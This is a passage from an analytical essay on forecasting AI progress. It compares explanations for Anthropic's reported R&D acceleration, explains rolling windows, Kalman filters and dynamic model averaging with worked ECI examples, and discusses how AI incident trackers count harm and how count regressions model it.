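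Tadepalli and METR are also partly answering different questions. If AI help disappeared and Anthropic cut R&D compute back to match, the whole 80% would be lost. METR's figure is then right, because AI was the reason for buying the compute. If a regulator instead froze R&D compute and left AI help in place, 36 of the 80 points would be lost. Tadepalli's split is useful for that case, and he uses it in his post to argue for rules that restrict R&D compute. A forecaster needs both predictors, since AI help and R&D compute could diverge if chips ran short.

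### A reasoning speed-up that came late

The blogger nostalgebraist has proposed that each laboratory sped up once, when it began reasoning training, but at different dates. A chart of the industry frontier hides the later speed-ups because it shows only the leading laboratory. This explanation does not involve AI help or R&D compute.

In the invented example below, both laboratories gain 7 points a year before they adopt reasoning training and 14 points a year afterwards. Laboratory A adopts it at the end of year 1 and laboratory B at the end of year 2.

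| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 100 | 107 | 121 | 135 | 149 |
| Laboratory B | 100 | 107 | 114 | 128 | 142 |
| Industry frontier | 100 | 107 | 121 | 135 | 149 |

The frontier has one break, at year 1. Laboratory B's pace doubles at year 2 because B is repeating what laboratory A did a year earlier. Someone with access only to B's records might instead credit whatever was new there at the time, such as AI coding agents. B's faster pace is real, but there is no reason to expect a further doubling.

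Industry totals can also mislead in the opposite direction. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up largely because Anthropic's share of revenue rose. If a company growing 3.5-fold a year starts with 90% of revenue and one growing tenfold starts with 10%, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate changes.

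METR's results give the late-switch account some support. The acceleration shrinks from 1.9× to 1.4× when other developers are included, as expected if Anthropic's earlier pace was unusually slow, and METR lists a slow start as one reason its estimate may be too high. The ECI frontier, which contains only released AI models, also fits this account because it shows no clear second break after 2024.

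The dates fit less well, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before METR's dividing line. The company may have expanded reinforcement learning heavily only later, but outsiders can't check that. Anthropic's earlier pace also doesn't look slow. Anthropic calculates that its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 gained about 13.6 AECI points a year, almost the same as the 14 ECI points a year gained by the industry's reasoning models. The two indexes may not use identical units, so this comparison is suggestive at most.

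Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, argues that laboratories can speed up without AI help, because the industry's acceleration in 2024 came at least 18 months before AI coding tools could have helped researchers much. He expects such a gain to be temporary, since it comes from expanding a method that is still inexpensive. His argument is a good reason not to credit AI automatically whenever progress speeds up, but it doesn't rule AI out as a cause in 2026, when the tools were far better. METR itself already allows for other causes in late 2025.

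### A one-off jump from a larger AI model

Some readers attribute most of the change to one AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They suspect that Mythos was much larger than its predecessors and used far more training compute. Faster coding does little to help a company get the chips for such a large training run.

By Anthropic's figures, Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 AECI points above the trend line through earlier AI models, or five months of progress at 13.6 points a year. The later Claude Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the same line. If AI help had sped up Anthropic's research in general, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too. However, Anthropic might have trained Opus 4.7 partly on Mythos Preview's outputs, in which case Opus 4.7 could have scored below the line without them.

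A single jump in scores can look like a faster pace of improvement. Suppose scores arrive evenly over a year, the underlying pace stays at 13.6 points per year, and all scores from the middle of the year onwards are 5.8 points higher. A straight line fitted to those scores rises by 13.6 + 1.5 × 5.8 = 22.3 points over the year, which is 1.6 times the old pace. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had estimated 1.7 times, so the jump could explain nearly all of that estimate.

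The main evidence against a single step change at Mythos comes from the newer internal AI models. If Mythos had only shifted the line upwards, its successors would still be 5.8 points above the old trend. A year at 1.9 times the old pace would put them about 12 points above it. thezvi concedes that one step change could explain the released models alone, but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. They do make it much less likely. However, a second, even larger model among them could produce another jump, and Anthropic has not published their sizes.

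### What would tell the accounts apart

More than one of these causes could be at work, and several combinations of them fit the past year's scores. The explanations differ more in their predictions about what happens next.

| Cause | What a forecaster should see |
|---|---|
| AI assistance | Progress keeps speeding up as AI does more of the research, including at other laboratories that use AI as heavily |
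| R&D compute | Progress slows if R&D compute stops growing, even while AI assistance improves |
| Late reasoning training | Anthropic settles at the industry's pace, with no further speed-up |
| A larger AI model | New scores run parallel to the old line, several points above it |

If the pace of progress fell from double the old rate back to the old rate, the change would be as large as the one METR reported, so about three new AI models should be enough to detect it. Separating the effects of AI assistance and R&D compute would take longer, because a company that gets more of one has reason to buy more of the other. Anthropic could separate them directly by giving some research teams an older AI model for a few months while keeping their compute the same.

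Outsiders need regular internal data to make these comparisons. Anthropic proposed three kinds on 17 September 2026, which Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* lists as the share of AI research that AI leads, the oversight of AI agents, and the compute that goes to AI R&D.

Anthropic measured the share by grading its work on a scale from Epoch AI, using Slack messages and other internal records. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without a human. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of the work had reached AL4 by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

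AI-led research can't have started the acceleration, because AI led almost none of the work in February, four months after METR's dividing line. Even in August, its direct effect was probably limited. If the 26% of work that AI led took no human time, the same staff could do 1 / 0.74, or 1.35 times, as much work. In Greenblatt's equation, that speeds up progress by only 1.18× without extra compute. Most of AI's effect would have to come from tasks where people and AI work together, which matches what Anthropic's staff told METR.

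The index measures who does the work, but not how much faster it gets done. An AI model could lead a quarter of the tasks without speeding up the project if researchers were waiting for experiments to finish. The index would be more useful for forecasting if Anthropic published it monthly alongside AECI scores and R&D compute, so that others could see which of the three changes first.

The oversight figures show how extensive AI use has become, though they concern safety more than the cause of the acceleration. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000.

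The compute figures are the least detailed of the three. Anthropic reported that, during one week in July, safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven R&D. Tadepalli's argument depends on whether total R&D compute has grown faster than before, which these percentages don't measure. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that part midway. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to host outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. They would be well placed to collect monthly figures on R&D compute, if Anthropic let them publish the results.

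## Letting coefficients change and averaging over equations

A forecaster who relies on break tests keeps one trend line until the evidence for a sudden change is strong, then splits the data in two. Other methods adjust continuously. They give recent data more weight, let the coefficients move a little with each observation, and take a weighted average of forecasts from several equations in case one stops working. Engineers and economists have used these methods for decades, but forecasters of AI progress have used only parts of them.

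### Rolling windows and discounting

With a rolling window, the forecaster fits the line only to the latest observations and drops the oldest one whenever a new one arrives. A short window lets the line adjust quickly to real changes, but also makes it more sensitive to noise.

A short window can change the estimate a lot. A line through the ECI scores of the six record-setting reasoning models from o1 to GPT-5 Pro rises by 10.2 points a year, and a line through the next six, from Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Fable 5, rises by 17.4. With a six-release window, the estimated pace would have risen by 70% in eight months, even though the search for a break found no clear change within the reasoning models.

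Discounting is a smoother version of the same idea, in which old data fade gradually instead of dropping out all at once. An observation i steps old gets a weight of λ^i, where the forgetting factor λ is slightly below 1. The effective window is about 1/(1 − λ) observations, so a factor of 0.9 corresponds to about 10 observations and 0.99 to about 100. With only 13 releases, a factor of 0.99 hardly discounts anything, since the oldest release keeps 89% of its weight.

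### A regression whose coefficients move

A time-varying regression treats the coefficient itself as something that changes. With one predictor, it has two equations:

y_t = x_t · θ_t + ε_t

θ_t = θ_(t−1) + δ_t

The first equation, the observation equation, relates the outcome y to the predictor x through the coefficient θ, with a measurement error ε of variance V. In the second, the coefficient follows a random walk, so it equals its previous value plus a random step δ of variance W. If W is zero, the model is an ordinary regression with a fixed coefficient.

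The Kalman filter updates the estimate of θ after each observation. It tracks the current estimate, θ̂, and its variance, P.

1. Add the uncertainty from the coefficient's possible movement: R = P + W.
2. Predict the outcome as x · θ̂ and compute the prediction error: e = y − x · θ̂.
3. Compute the gain, which sets how far the estimate should move: K = x·R / (x²·R + V).
4. Move the estimate to θ̂ + K·e and reduce its variance to (1 − K·x)·R.

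The gain is large when the coefficient is uncertain and small when the measurements are noisy. A surprising score therefore changes the estimate a lot only if the forecaster was unsure of the coefficient and considers the score reliable.

Choosing W is difficult, especially with several coefficients. Raftery, Kárný and Ettler avoid the choice in *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging* (2010) by replacing the first step with R = P/λ. With λ = 0.9, the variance grows by 11% before each new observation, which has the same effect as discounting old data.

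For example, let y be the rise in the ECI since the previous release and x the time between releases in years, so θ is the pace in points a year. Suppose a forecaster in December 2024 expects 6 points a year, with a standard deviation of 4, and assumes a measurement error of 2.5 points. Between o1 and GPT-5, 0.638 years later, the score rises by 7.33 points instead of the predicted 3.83. The gain is 0.84, so the estimated pace rises to 6 + 0.84 × 3.50, or 8.9 points a year. GPT-5.5 Pro then scores 11.71 points above GPT-5, and the estimate rises to 12.2.

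The estimate moves in the right direction but takes several releases to complete the change. A random walk suits a coefficient that drifts in small steps, but it adapts slowly to a jump like the one in 2024. Raising W speeds up the response but makes the estimate more sensitive to noise. The regression also uses the same predictors throughout, so it can't switch from pre-training compute to reinforcement-learning compute unless both were in the equation from the start.

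### Bayesian model averaging

If several equations are plausible, a forecaster can use all of them. Bayesian model averaging (the "models" here are forecasting equations) gives each equation a weight based on how well it has predicted:

weight of equation k ∝ starting weight × f_k(y₁) × f_k(y₂) × … × f_k(y_n)

Here f_k(y) is the probability density that equation k assigned to the outcome y before it was known. An equation loses weight when outcomes fall far from its predictions. It also loses weight when its forecasts are wide, because a wide forecast assigns a low density to every outcome. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the individual forecasts.

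A plain average with equal weights is surprisingly competitive. *Forecasting US inflation by Bayesian model averaging* (2009) reports that it gave consistently good results in earlier work, although Bayesian weights generally did better in the paper's own tests. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts AI benchmark scores by taking a plain average of two forecasts, each based on a different way of adding hints to the questions.

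The Bayesian weights assume that one equation is right for the whole period. Suppose equation A gives the observed result of each of 20 releases 1.5 times the probability that equation B does. A's weight is then 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, times B's. If the world changes and B becomes better by the same factor, B needs another 20 releases to match A's weight.

### Dynamic model averaging

Raftery and colleagues shorten this delay with a second forgetting factor, α, which applies to the equations' weights. Before each new observation, the forecaster raises every weight to the power α and rescales the weights to sum to 1, which makes them slightly more equal. The new outcome then updates them as before. In the example above, with α = 0.9, A's lead after 20 releases is only 35 to 1, and B catches up after six more.

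For two equations that start level, the result is

log(weight of A / weight of B) = Σ α^(n−t) · log(f_A(y_t) / f_B(y_t))

This is the Bayesian sum of evidence, but with older evidence discounted. If α and λ both equal 1, the method is ordinary Bayesian model averaging. Each equation has its own Kalman filter, so its coefficients can drift while weight moves between equations. The forecaster does not have to specify the probability of switching from each equation to every other one, which would take over 16,000 numbers for 128 equations. Adding a tiny constant to each weight keeps it above zero, so an equation can regain weight later.

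Raftery and colleagues developed the method for a steel mill that had to predict the thickness of a metal strip before a gauge could measure it. The data were 19,058 measurements from a single strip. In the unstable early phase, the best of three existing equations had a mean squared error of 77.5, while dynamic averaging over 17 equations had 68.9. Once the process settled, their errors were 20.7 and 20.6. In a simulation where the true equation changed partway through, the correct equation had the highest weight for 69% of the samples before the change and 65% after it.

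### How it performed on inflation

As with AI progress, predictors of inflation that worked in one decade may fail in the next. *Forecasting Inflation Using Dynamic Model Averaging* (Koop and Korobilis, 2011) uses quarterly US data from 1960 to 2008 and 14 candidate predictors, including unemployment, interest rates and a survey of expected inflation. Including or excluding each predictor gives 2¹⁴, or 16,384, equations.

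The table gives mean squared forecast errors from 1970 onwards for one measure of inflation, the GDP deflator. Lower is better.

| Method | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic averaging, both factors 0.95 | 14.96 | 17.06 | 21.38 |
| Dynamic averaging, both factors 0.99 | 14.60 | 18.60 | 25.42 |
| Bayesian averaging without forgetting | 15.60 | 20.20 | 29.99 |
| Rolling window of 40 quarters, all predictors | 16.65 | 18.68 | 23.63 |
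| Time-varying regression, all predictors | 28.05 | 31.45 | 42.11 |
| Assuming no change | 19.00 | 28.96 | 53.30 |

The time-varying regression with every predictor did badly because it had too many coefficients to estimate. Dynamic averaging gave more weight to small equations, and for forecasts one quarter ahead, its average equation nearly always had three predictors or fewer.

Dynamic averaging with the faster factors reduced the error by only about 10% for this measure compared with the rolling window. The reduction was larger for consumer spending prices, at 35% one quarter ahead and about 15% two years ahead. Another version of ordinary Bayesian averaging had an error of 14.35 for the GDP deflator one quarter ahead, slightly lower than either dynamic version, but it did worse than the faster version at the longer horizons. Dynamic averaging is a useful but not dramatic improvement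 on the rolling window, which is itself a simple and sensible method.

The weights sometimes changed abruptly. The short-term interest rate was a good predictor in the 1970s, then lost nearly all its weight around 1980. The survey of expected inflation was a poor predictor at first and became the dominant one after the mid-1980s. A random-walk coefficient would have adjusted to these changes only slowly.

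Koop and Korobilis also compared their forecasts with those of the Federal Reserve's staff, who have far more information. With the faster forgetting factors, dynamic averaging had an average error 15% smaller than the staff's one quarter ahead and about the same a year ahead. *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection* (2022) extended the idea by letting the forecaster choose the measure of error that sets the weights, and by making the speed of forgetting more flexible. The extended method often outperformed more complex ones on economic data.

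### A worked example with ECI scores

Two simple equations can show how the weights change. Both start from the latest ECI score, and one adds 6 points a year while the other adds 14. They begin with equal weights. The prediction error has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and α is 0.9. The scores are Epoch AI's values for o1 (142.67 on 17 December 2024), GPT-5 (150.00 on 7 August 2025) and GPT-5.5 Pro (161.71 on 23 April 2026).

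| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Years since the previous score | 0.638 | 0.709 |
| Forecast at 6 points a year | 146.50 | 154.25 |
| Forecast at 14 points a year | 151.60 | 159.93 |
| Actual score | 150.00 | 161.71 |
| Evidence for the faster slope | 2.17 to 1 | 66 to 1 |
| Weight on the faster slope afterwards | 0.68 | 0.99 |

With normally distributed errors, the evidence is exp[(e₆² − e₁₄²) / (2 × 2.5²)], where e₆ and e₁₄ are the two forecasts' errors. For GPT-5 this is exp[(3.50² − 1.60²) / 12.5], or 2.17, which gives a weight of 2.17 / 3.17. Forgetting then reduces the odds to 2.17^0.9, or 2.01. Multiplying by 66, the evidence from GPT-5.5 Pro, gives odds of 133 to 1, or a weight of 0.993.

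The combined forecast for GPT-5.5 Pro, made with the weights after forgetting, is 158.0, which is 3.7 points too low. The faster equation alone gives a forecast 1.8 points too low. Averaging loses some accuracy when one equation turns out to be clearly better, but it reduces the risk of relying on the worse one when the forecaster can't tell in advance which will be better.

The assumed error affects the result far more than the forgetting factor does.

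| Error (points) | Forgetting factor | Weight after GPT-5 | Weight after GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.990 |
| 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.993 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.993 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

Adding Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.48 on 9 June 2026, lowers the weight from 0.993 to 0.987, with most of the fall due to forgetting. The score matches the slower forecast almost exactly. But only 47 days had passed since GPT-5.5 Pro, so the two forecasts were one point apart and the score gave little evidence about which slope was right.

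The example illustrates the method but does not test the slopes, because Epoch AI estimated the slope of 14 from data that include these scores.

The choice of three releases also matters. The ECI has nine records between o1 and GPT-5.5 Pro, including GPT-5. Updating after every record, with the same error and forgetting factor, gives a final weight of only 0.59 on the faster slope. The scores rise by the same total over the same period, but each step is so short that the two forecasts differ by about a point, well within the assumed error. Restarting from the latest score also treats every error as a lasting shift in level, so ten steps build up far more uncertainty than two. If both lines instead run from o1 without restarting, GPT-5.5 Pro's score alone favours the faster slope by about 15,000 to 1. A weight of 0.99 therefore means little until the forecaster decides whether errors fade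 or accumulate.

### What forecasters of AI use instead

No published forecast of AI progress appears to use dynamic model averaging in full. Several use related methods, mostly with weights that stay fixed or come from the forecasters' judgement.

The most similar methods are hierarchical Bayesian fits, which estimate many separate quantities, such as the difficulty of each task, together with the distribution those quantities come from. Estimates for tasks or AI models with little data are then informed by data from the rest. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* applies this approach to METR's task results and combines it with four shapes for the growth of ability. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ. The table gives the mean dates at which the 50% time horizon reaches two lengths.

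| Trend in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |

The fourth shape levels off and almost never reaches either length. The post's author concludes that forecasters have to rely on their prior beliefs to choose between the shapes. Averaging can't remove that reliance, because equations that predict past data equally well keep roughly their starting weights.

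Korenblit, a data science student, added a fifth candidate to the analysis, two lines joined at a breakpoint. He weighted it against the single line by stacking, which chooses the weights so that the combined equation best predicts data left out of the fit. The two-line equation got 64% of the weight, with a break in early 2024. He calls the result "a lean, not a clear win", which is fair. The weight also covers the whole period, so it can't show one equation replacing another partway through.

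The results of a hierarchical fit depend on how it divides the noise between its layers. The post puts the 80% time horizon of the best AI models at about a tenth of METR's figure, while another Bayesian version by Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, gives 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspects that the post treats errors in the estimated human times as real differences in task difficulty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that Bayesian versions are fairly unlikely to move the horizons outside the existing confidence intervals, but that METR had not explored them thoroughly.

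*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, links successive releases more directly. It replaces the single score with four skills and assumes that each release in a family, such as Claude Opus, will probably improve on the one before, with a larger expected gain if more time has passed. This resembles a random walk with an upward drift, applied to ability instead of a coefficient. The results depend heavily on this assumption because only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score. Even with it, four of ten runs settled on a different solution from the other six. The best AI models have probably passed average humans at abstract puzzles in the majority solution, but not in the other. To forecast, the lab extends each skill at its rate over a window of a year and a half, which is effectively a rolling window.

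Published timelines also mix scenarios. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) predicts when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It combines three methods, based on the time horizon, company revenue and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. One author's central estimates are a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

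Each author weights the three methods by judgement, and uplift gets the most weight. The update gives two reasons for not relying on the time horizon alone. It is unclear which horizon, if any, would be long enough for AI to replace the engineers, and people disagree strongly about the shape of future growth, which can change the forecast enormously. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) also points out that there is little data on that shape. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* shows how much the shape matters in an earlier version of the forecast, where one parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. Changing that parameter from 0.92 to 1, which means steady doubling, moves the date for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045.

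For one of the forecasters, all three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) supports this kind of reasoning when the trend lines are independent. These three are only partly independent, because they all feed into the same larger simulation and the same person chose their inputs. The forecasters acknowledge in the update that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views. Weighting the methods by past accuracy would be a useful check, but the event has not happened yet, so the forecasters would have to score each method on nearer predictions, such as next year's revenue or time horizon.

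### Why dynamic averaging is hard to use here

Dynamic averaging learns from repeated forecasts, and AI releases provide few of them. Koop and Korobilis had 196 quarters of data and the steel mill had 19,058 measurements, while the ECI has 13 records for reasoning models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gave a similar reason for using a two-parameter curve: with only 12 frontier models to fit, more parameters would probably make its predictions worse. The gap between successive ECI records has also ranged from 16 to 104 days, so a forgetting factor applied at each release discounts the past faster when releases are frequent. Applying it per month would be more consistent.

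Predictors that rise together cause a different problem, because new releases barely help to tell their equations apart. An equation based on compute and one based on the date make almost the same forecasts as long as compute grows steadily. Suppose two equations differ by 0.4 points on each release, as in the earlier example of compute and better methods, and one of them is exactly right. With an error of 2.5 points, a typical release would raise the weight on the correct equation from 50% to 50.3%. Reaching 95% would take about 230 releases, or 33 years at the recent pace. The weights would start to move quickly only if compute growth changed, which is when a forecaster would most need them to be right already.

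Scores also change after publication, because Epoch AI estimates all AI models and benchmarks together and new results can shift old scores. ProPakistani reported a score of 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026, and the September data give 161.71. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 153.99 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* to 153.06. Using 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro in the worked example, with everything else unchanged, cuts the odds for the faster slope from 133 to 28. Its weight falls only from 0.993 to 0.966, but a revision of that size could reverse the ranking if the odds were closer to even.

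Official economic statistics are also revised after publication, so Koop and Korobilis made each forecast only from the figures available at the time. A fair test of dynamic averaging on AI progress would need an archive of every past version of the ECI, with the date each score first appeared. It would also need a short list of equations fixed in advance, so that nobody could add the best-fitting one after seeing the scores.

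## Forecasting AI incident rates

Regulators and insurers want to know how often AI will cause harm, which they can't learn from a forecast of test scores. Forecasting incidents requires different methods because the data are counts, most incidents are recorded through news reports, and the number of incidents depends on how many people use AI as well as on what AI models can do.

### What the trackers count

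The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a crowd-sourced collection of media reports about harm involving AI. It groups all reports on the same event under one incident number. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in the database in October 2025.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a more automated tracker called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AIM also counts hazards, meaning dangers that have not yet caused harm. Another tracker, AIAAIC, selects its incidents directly, as the AIID does. The three trackers overlap, so *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) had to merge duplicate records before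 comparing 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors.

RockCyber reports that Stanford's AI Index gives 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) for 2024, up 56.4% from 2023, and 362 for 2025. TechRound (2026) gives 346 for 2025, including 179 deepfakes. The totals can differ because the AIID keeps adding incidents to past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

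More recent figures count additions to the database, not events. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 108 new incident numbers from November 2025 to January 2026, and a later roundup reports 148 from May to July. The numbering implies another 109 from February to April, for a total of 365 in nine months. But Atherton notes that the latest batch includes a concentrated set of reports from Kosovo and previously reported cases that editors had only just worked through. A jump in additions can therefore reflect what the editors chose to work on.

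AIM's counts are much higher. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) reports about 20 incidents and hazards a month in 2018, over 500 by late 2023 and a peak of 844 in early 2024. However, AIM used the detection method described in OECD's *Event Registry data* only until November 2024, so a forecaster can't simply join these counts to later ones.

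### Recorded incidents and harmful events

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harmful events per use × share of events recorded

The share of incidents that get recorded differs greatly between kinds of harm. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 incidents in the AI Incident Database from May to November 2025 and found that 61% were misuse and 27% were unreliable outputs. It found few cases of bias or of systems getting worse over time, probably because companies seldom disclose these internal failures.

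Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched both trackers for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. In the AIID they found 12 entries for 2025. Some described one person, while others summarised problems across whole platforms, so the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. In AIM they found 77 matches for the same year, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

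Self-driving cars allow a direct check of the AIID's counts, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AIID's monthly counts from January 2019 to February 2025. The correlation was only 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months raised it no higher than 0.20. When Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its reported collisions fell from six to eight a month to almost none. The AIID's count of self-driving incidents rose slightly around the same time, as press coverage spiked. The AIID also covers places outside California, so the comparison is not quite fair, but the database clearly missed a large change in the number of collisions.

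New reporting laws will not quickly make AI incident rates easier to forecast. The EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and California and New York have narrower laws for the largest developers. Mengesha and colleagues note that none of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports. If a new reporting requirement does add cases to a public count, the count will jump when the requirement takes effect, even if AI systems have not become more dangerous.

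### The count equation

Forecasters usually model incidents with a logarithmic equation:

log(expected incidents) = log(exposure) + a + b₁·x₁ + b₂·x₂ + …

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as users, queries, miles driven or hours that AI agents work. The constant a sets the base rate, and each x is a predictor, such as media attention, with its coefficient b. Log exposure is an offset, which means its coefficient is fixed at 1, so doubling exposure doubles the expected incidents if nothing else changes. Because the equation is in logarithms, raising a predictor by one unit multiplies the expected count by e^b, so a coefficient of 0.69 roughly doubles it.

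The equation gives only the expected count, but a forecaster also needs to know how much actual counts will vary around it. The Poisson version assumes that incidents happen independently, which makes the variance equal to the mean. With 10 expected incidents a month, the standard deviation is √10, or about 3.2.

AI incidents tend to come in clusters, for instance when many people misuse a new tool at once or a famous case sends journalists looking for similar ones. The negative binomial version allows for this. *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* (2025), a paper on epidemics, gives its variance as

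variance = μ + c·μ²

where μ is the expected count and c measures the extra scatter. If μ is 10 and c is 1.5, the variance is 160 and the standard deviation 12.6. A month with 25 incidents would then be unremarkable, but under the Poisson version it would look like an emergency. Using the Poisson version on clustered data also makes predictors look far more certain than they are. In this example the standard errors would be about four times too small.

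Exposure is the hardest part to obtain. Companies sometimes publish total user numbers, but forecasting harmful medical advice requires the number of medical conversations, and forecasting accidents by AI agents requires the agents' working hours and permissions. Anthropic has published the share of agent decisions that its monitor blocked, which is a rare example of a rate per use, but it covers only the company's own platform.

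### When incidents double and the rate falls

Suppose an AI service handled 1 billion queries last year and a tracker recorded 100 incidents. This year it handles 4 billion and the tracker records 200. The logarithm of the incident count rises by 0.69 and the logarithm of exposure (queries) rises by 1.39, so the remaining terms must fall by 0.69, which means that recorded incidents per query have halved.

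Whether harm per query has also halved depends on the share of events that the tracker records. The table compares three possibilities for this year.

| | Last year | This year, same share recorded | This year, larger share | This year, smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1 billion | 4 billion | 4 billion | 4 billion |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Share of events recorded | 10% | 10% | 20% | 2.5% |
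| Harmful events | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Harmful events per billion queries | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 2,000 |

The smaller share is a realistic worry, since newspapers may lose interest in a kind of failure once it becomes common.

Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's disclosures instead of news reports to estimate how often chatbots respond harmfully to users at risk of suicide. OpenAI had disclosed that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had also disclosed how often its models responded badly in difficult test conversations. The researchers applied these figures to all chatbots in the United States and estimated that such conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The estimated rate of harmful responses per conversation fell from 60% to 33%, but their total number rose from 2.4 million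 to 4 million.

The evidence for the fall in the rate comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own tests, in which the share of bad responses dropped from about 60% to 8% during 2025. Companion apps that tend to agree with their users may not have improved in the same way. Mengesha and colleagues used simulations to account for errors in each estimate and found a 59% probability that exposure rose while the rate fell, and a 10% probability that both rose. The remaining 32% was inconclusive.

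*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) attempted the same comparison for frontier AI as a whole. Its incident index averages AIID entries, lawsuits, and enforcement figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its usage index combines user numbers, messages, tokens generated and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, incidents rose 3.8-fold and usage 19-fold, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell to about 20% of its 2023 level. Removing any one data series left that figure between 11% and 31%.

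The fall in incidents relative to usage is fairly convincing, but its estimated size isn't. Reasoning models generate many more tokens per answer, which raises measured usage without proportionally increasing the opportunities for harm. Some of the incident series measure enforcement, such as the number of accounts Anthropic banned, and a company can ban more accounts by looking harder. Removing both the AIID and the lawsuits made the ratio rise sharply, though gaps in the 2023 company data partly explain that. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, which a count can't capture.

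### Forecasts and their errors

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats forecasting as an extension of finding patterns in past incidents. Published forecasts are still rudimentary, and neither of the two below has a published error measured on held-out data.

Abraham and colleagues fitted a negative binomial regression to 296 deepfake incidents in the AIID from March 2017 to September 2025. They measured exposure by the number of GitHub stars on eight deepfake tools, giving older stars less weight. The predictors were time, time squared and Google searches for "deepfake".

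They made the forecasts separately, with three standard methods that use only past counts. The AIID had recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month from February to September 2025. For the following year, the methods forecast 2.6 a month assuming the peak had passed, 8.8 assuming the count would level off, and 16.4 assuming it would keep growing. The average, 9.3, is of little use because the highest forecast is about six times the lowest. For self-driving cars, an ordinary time-series method forecast 0.8 incidents a month, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 2.5. Count equations matter because they rule out impossible negative values like these.

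Cebrian and colleagues forecast monthly AI incidents by applying exponential smoothing, which gives recent months more weight, to AIM data from January 2018 to October 2024. They used no predictors. Their three scenarios for 2030 were more than 2,500 incidents a month, about 1,000, and fewer than in 2024. They attributed the differences to the strength of regulation, but regulation was not a variable in the data, so the scenarios illustrate possible futures. AIM changed its method one month after their data ended, which makes the scenarios hard to check.

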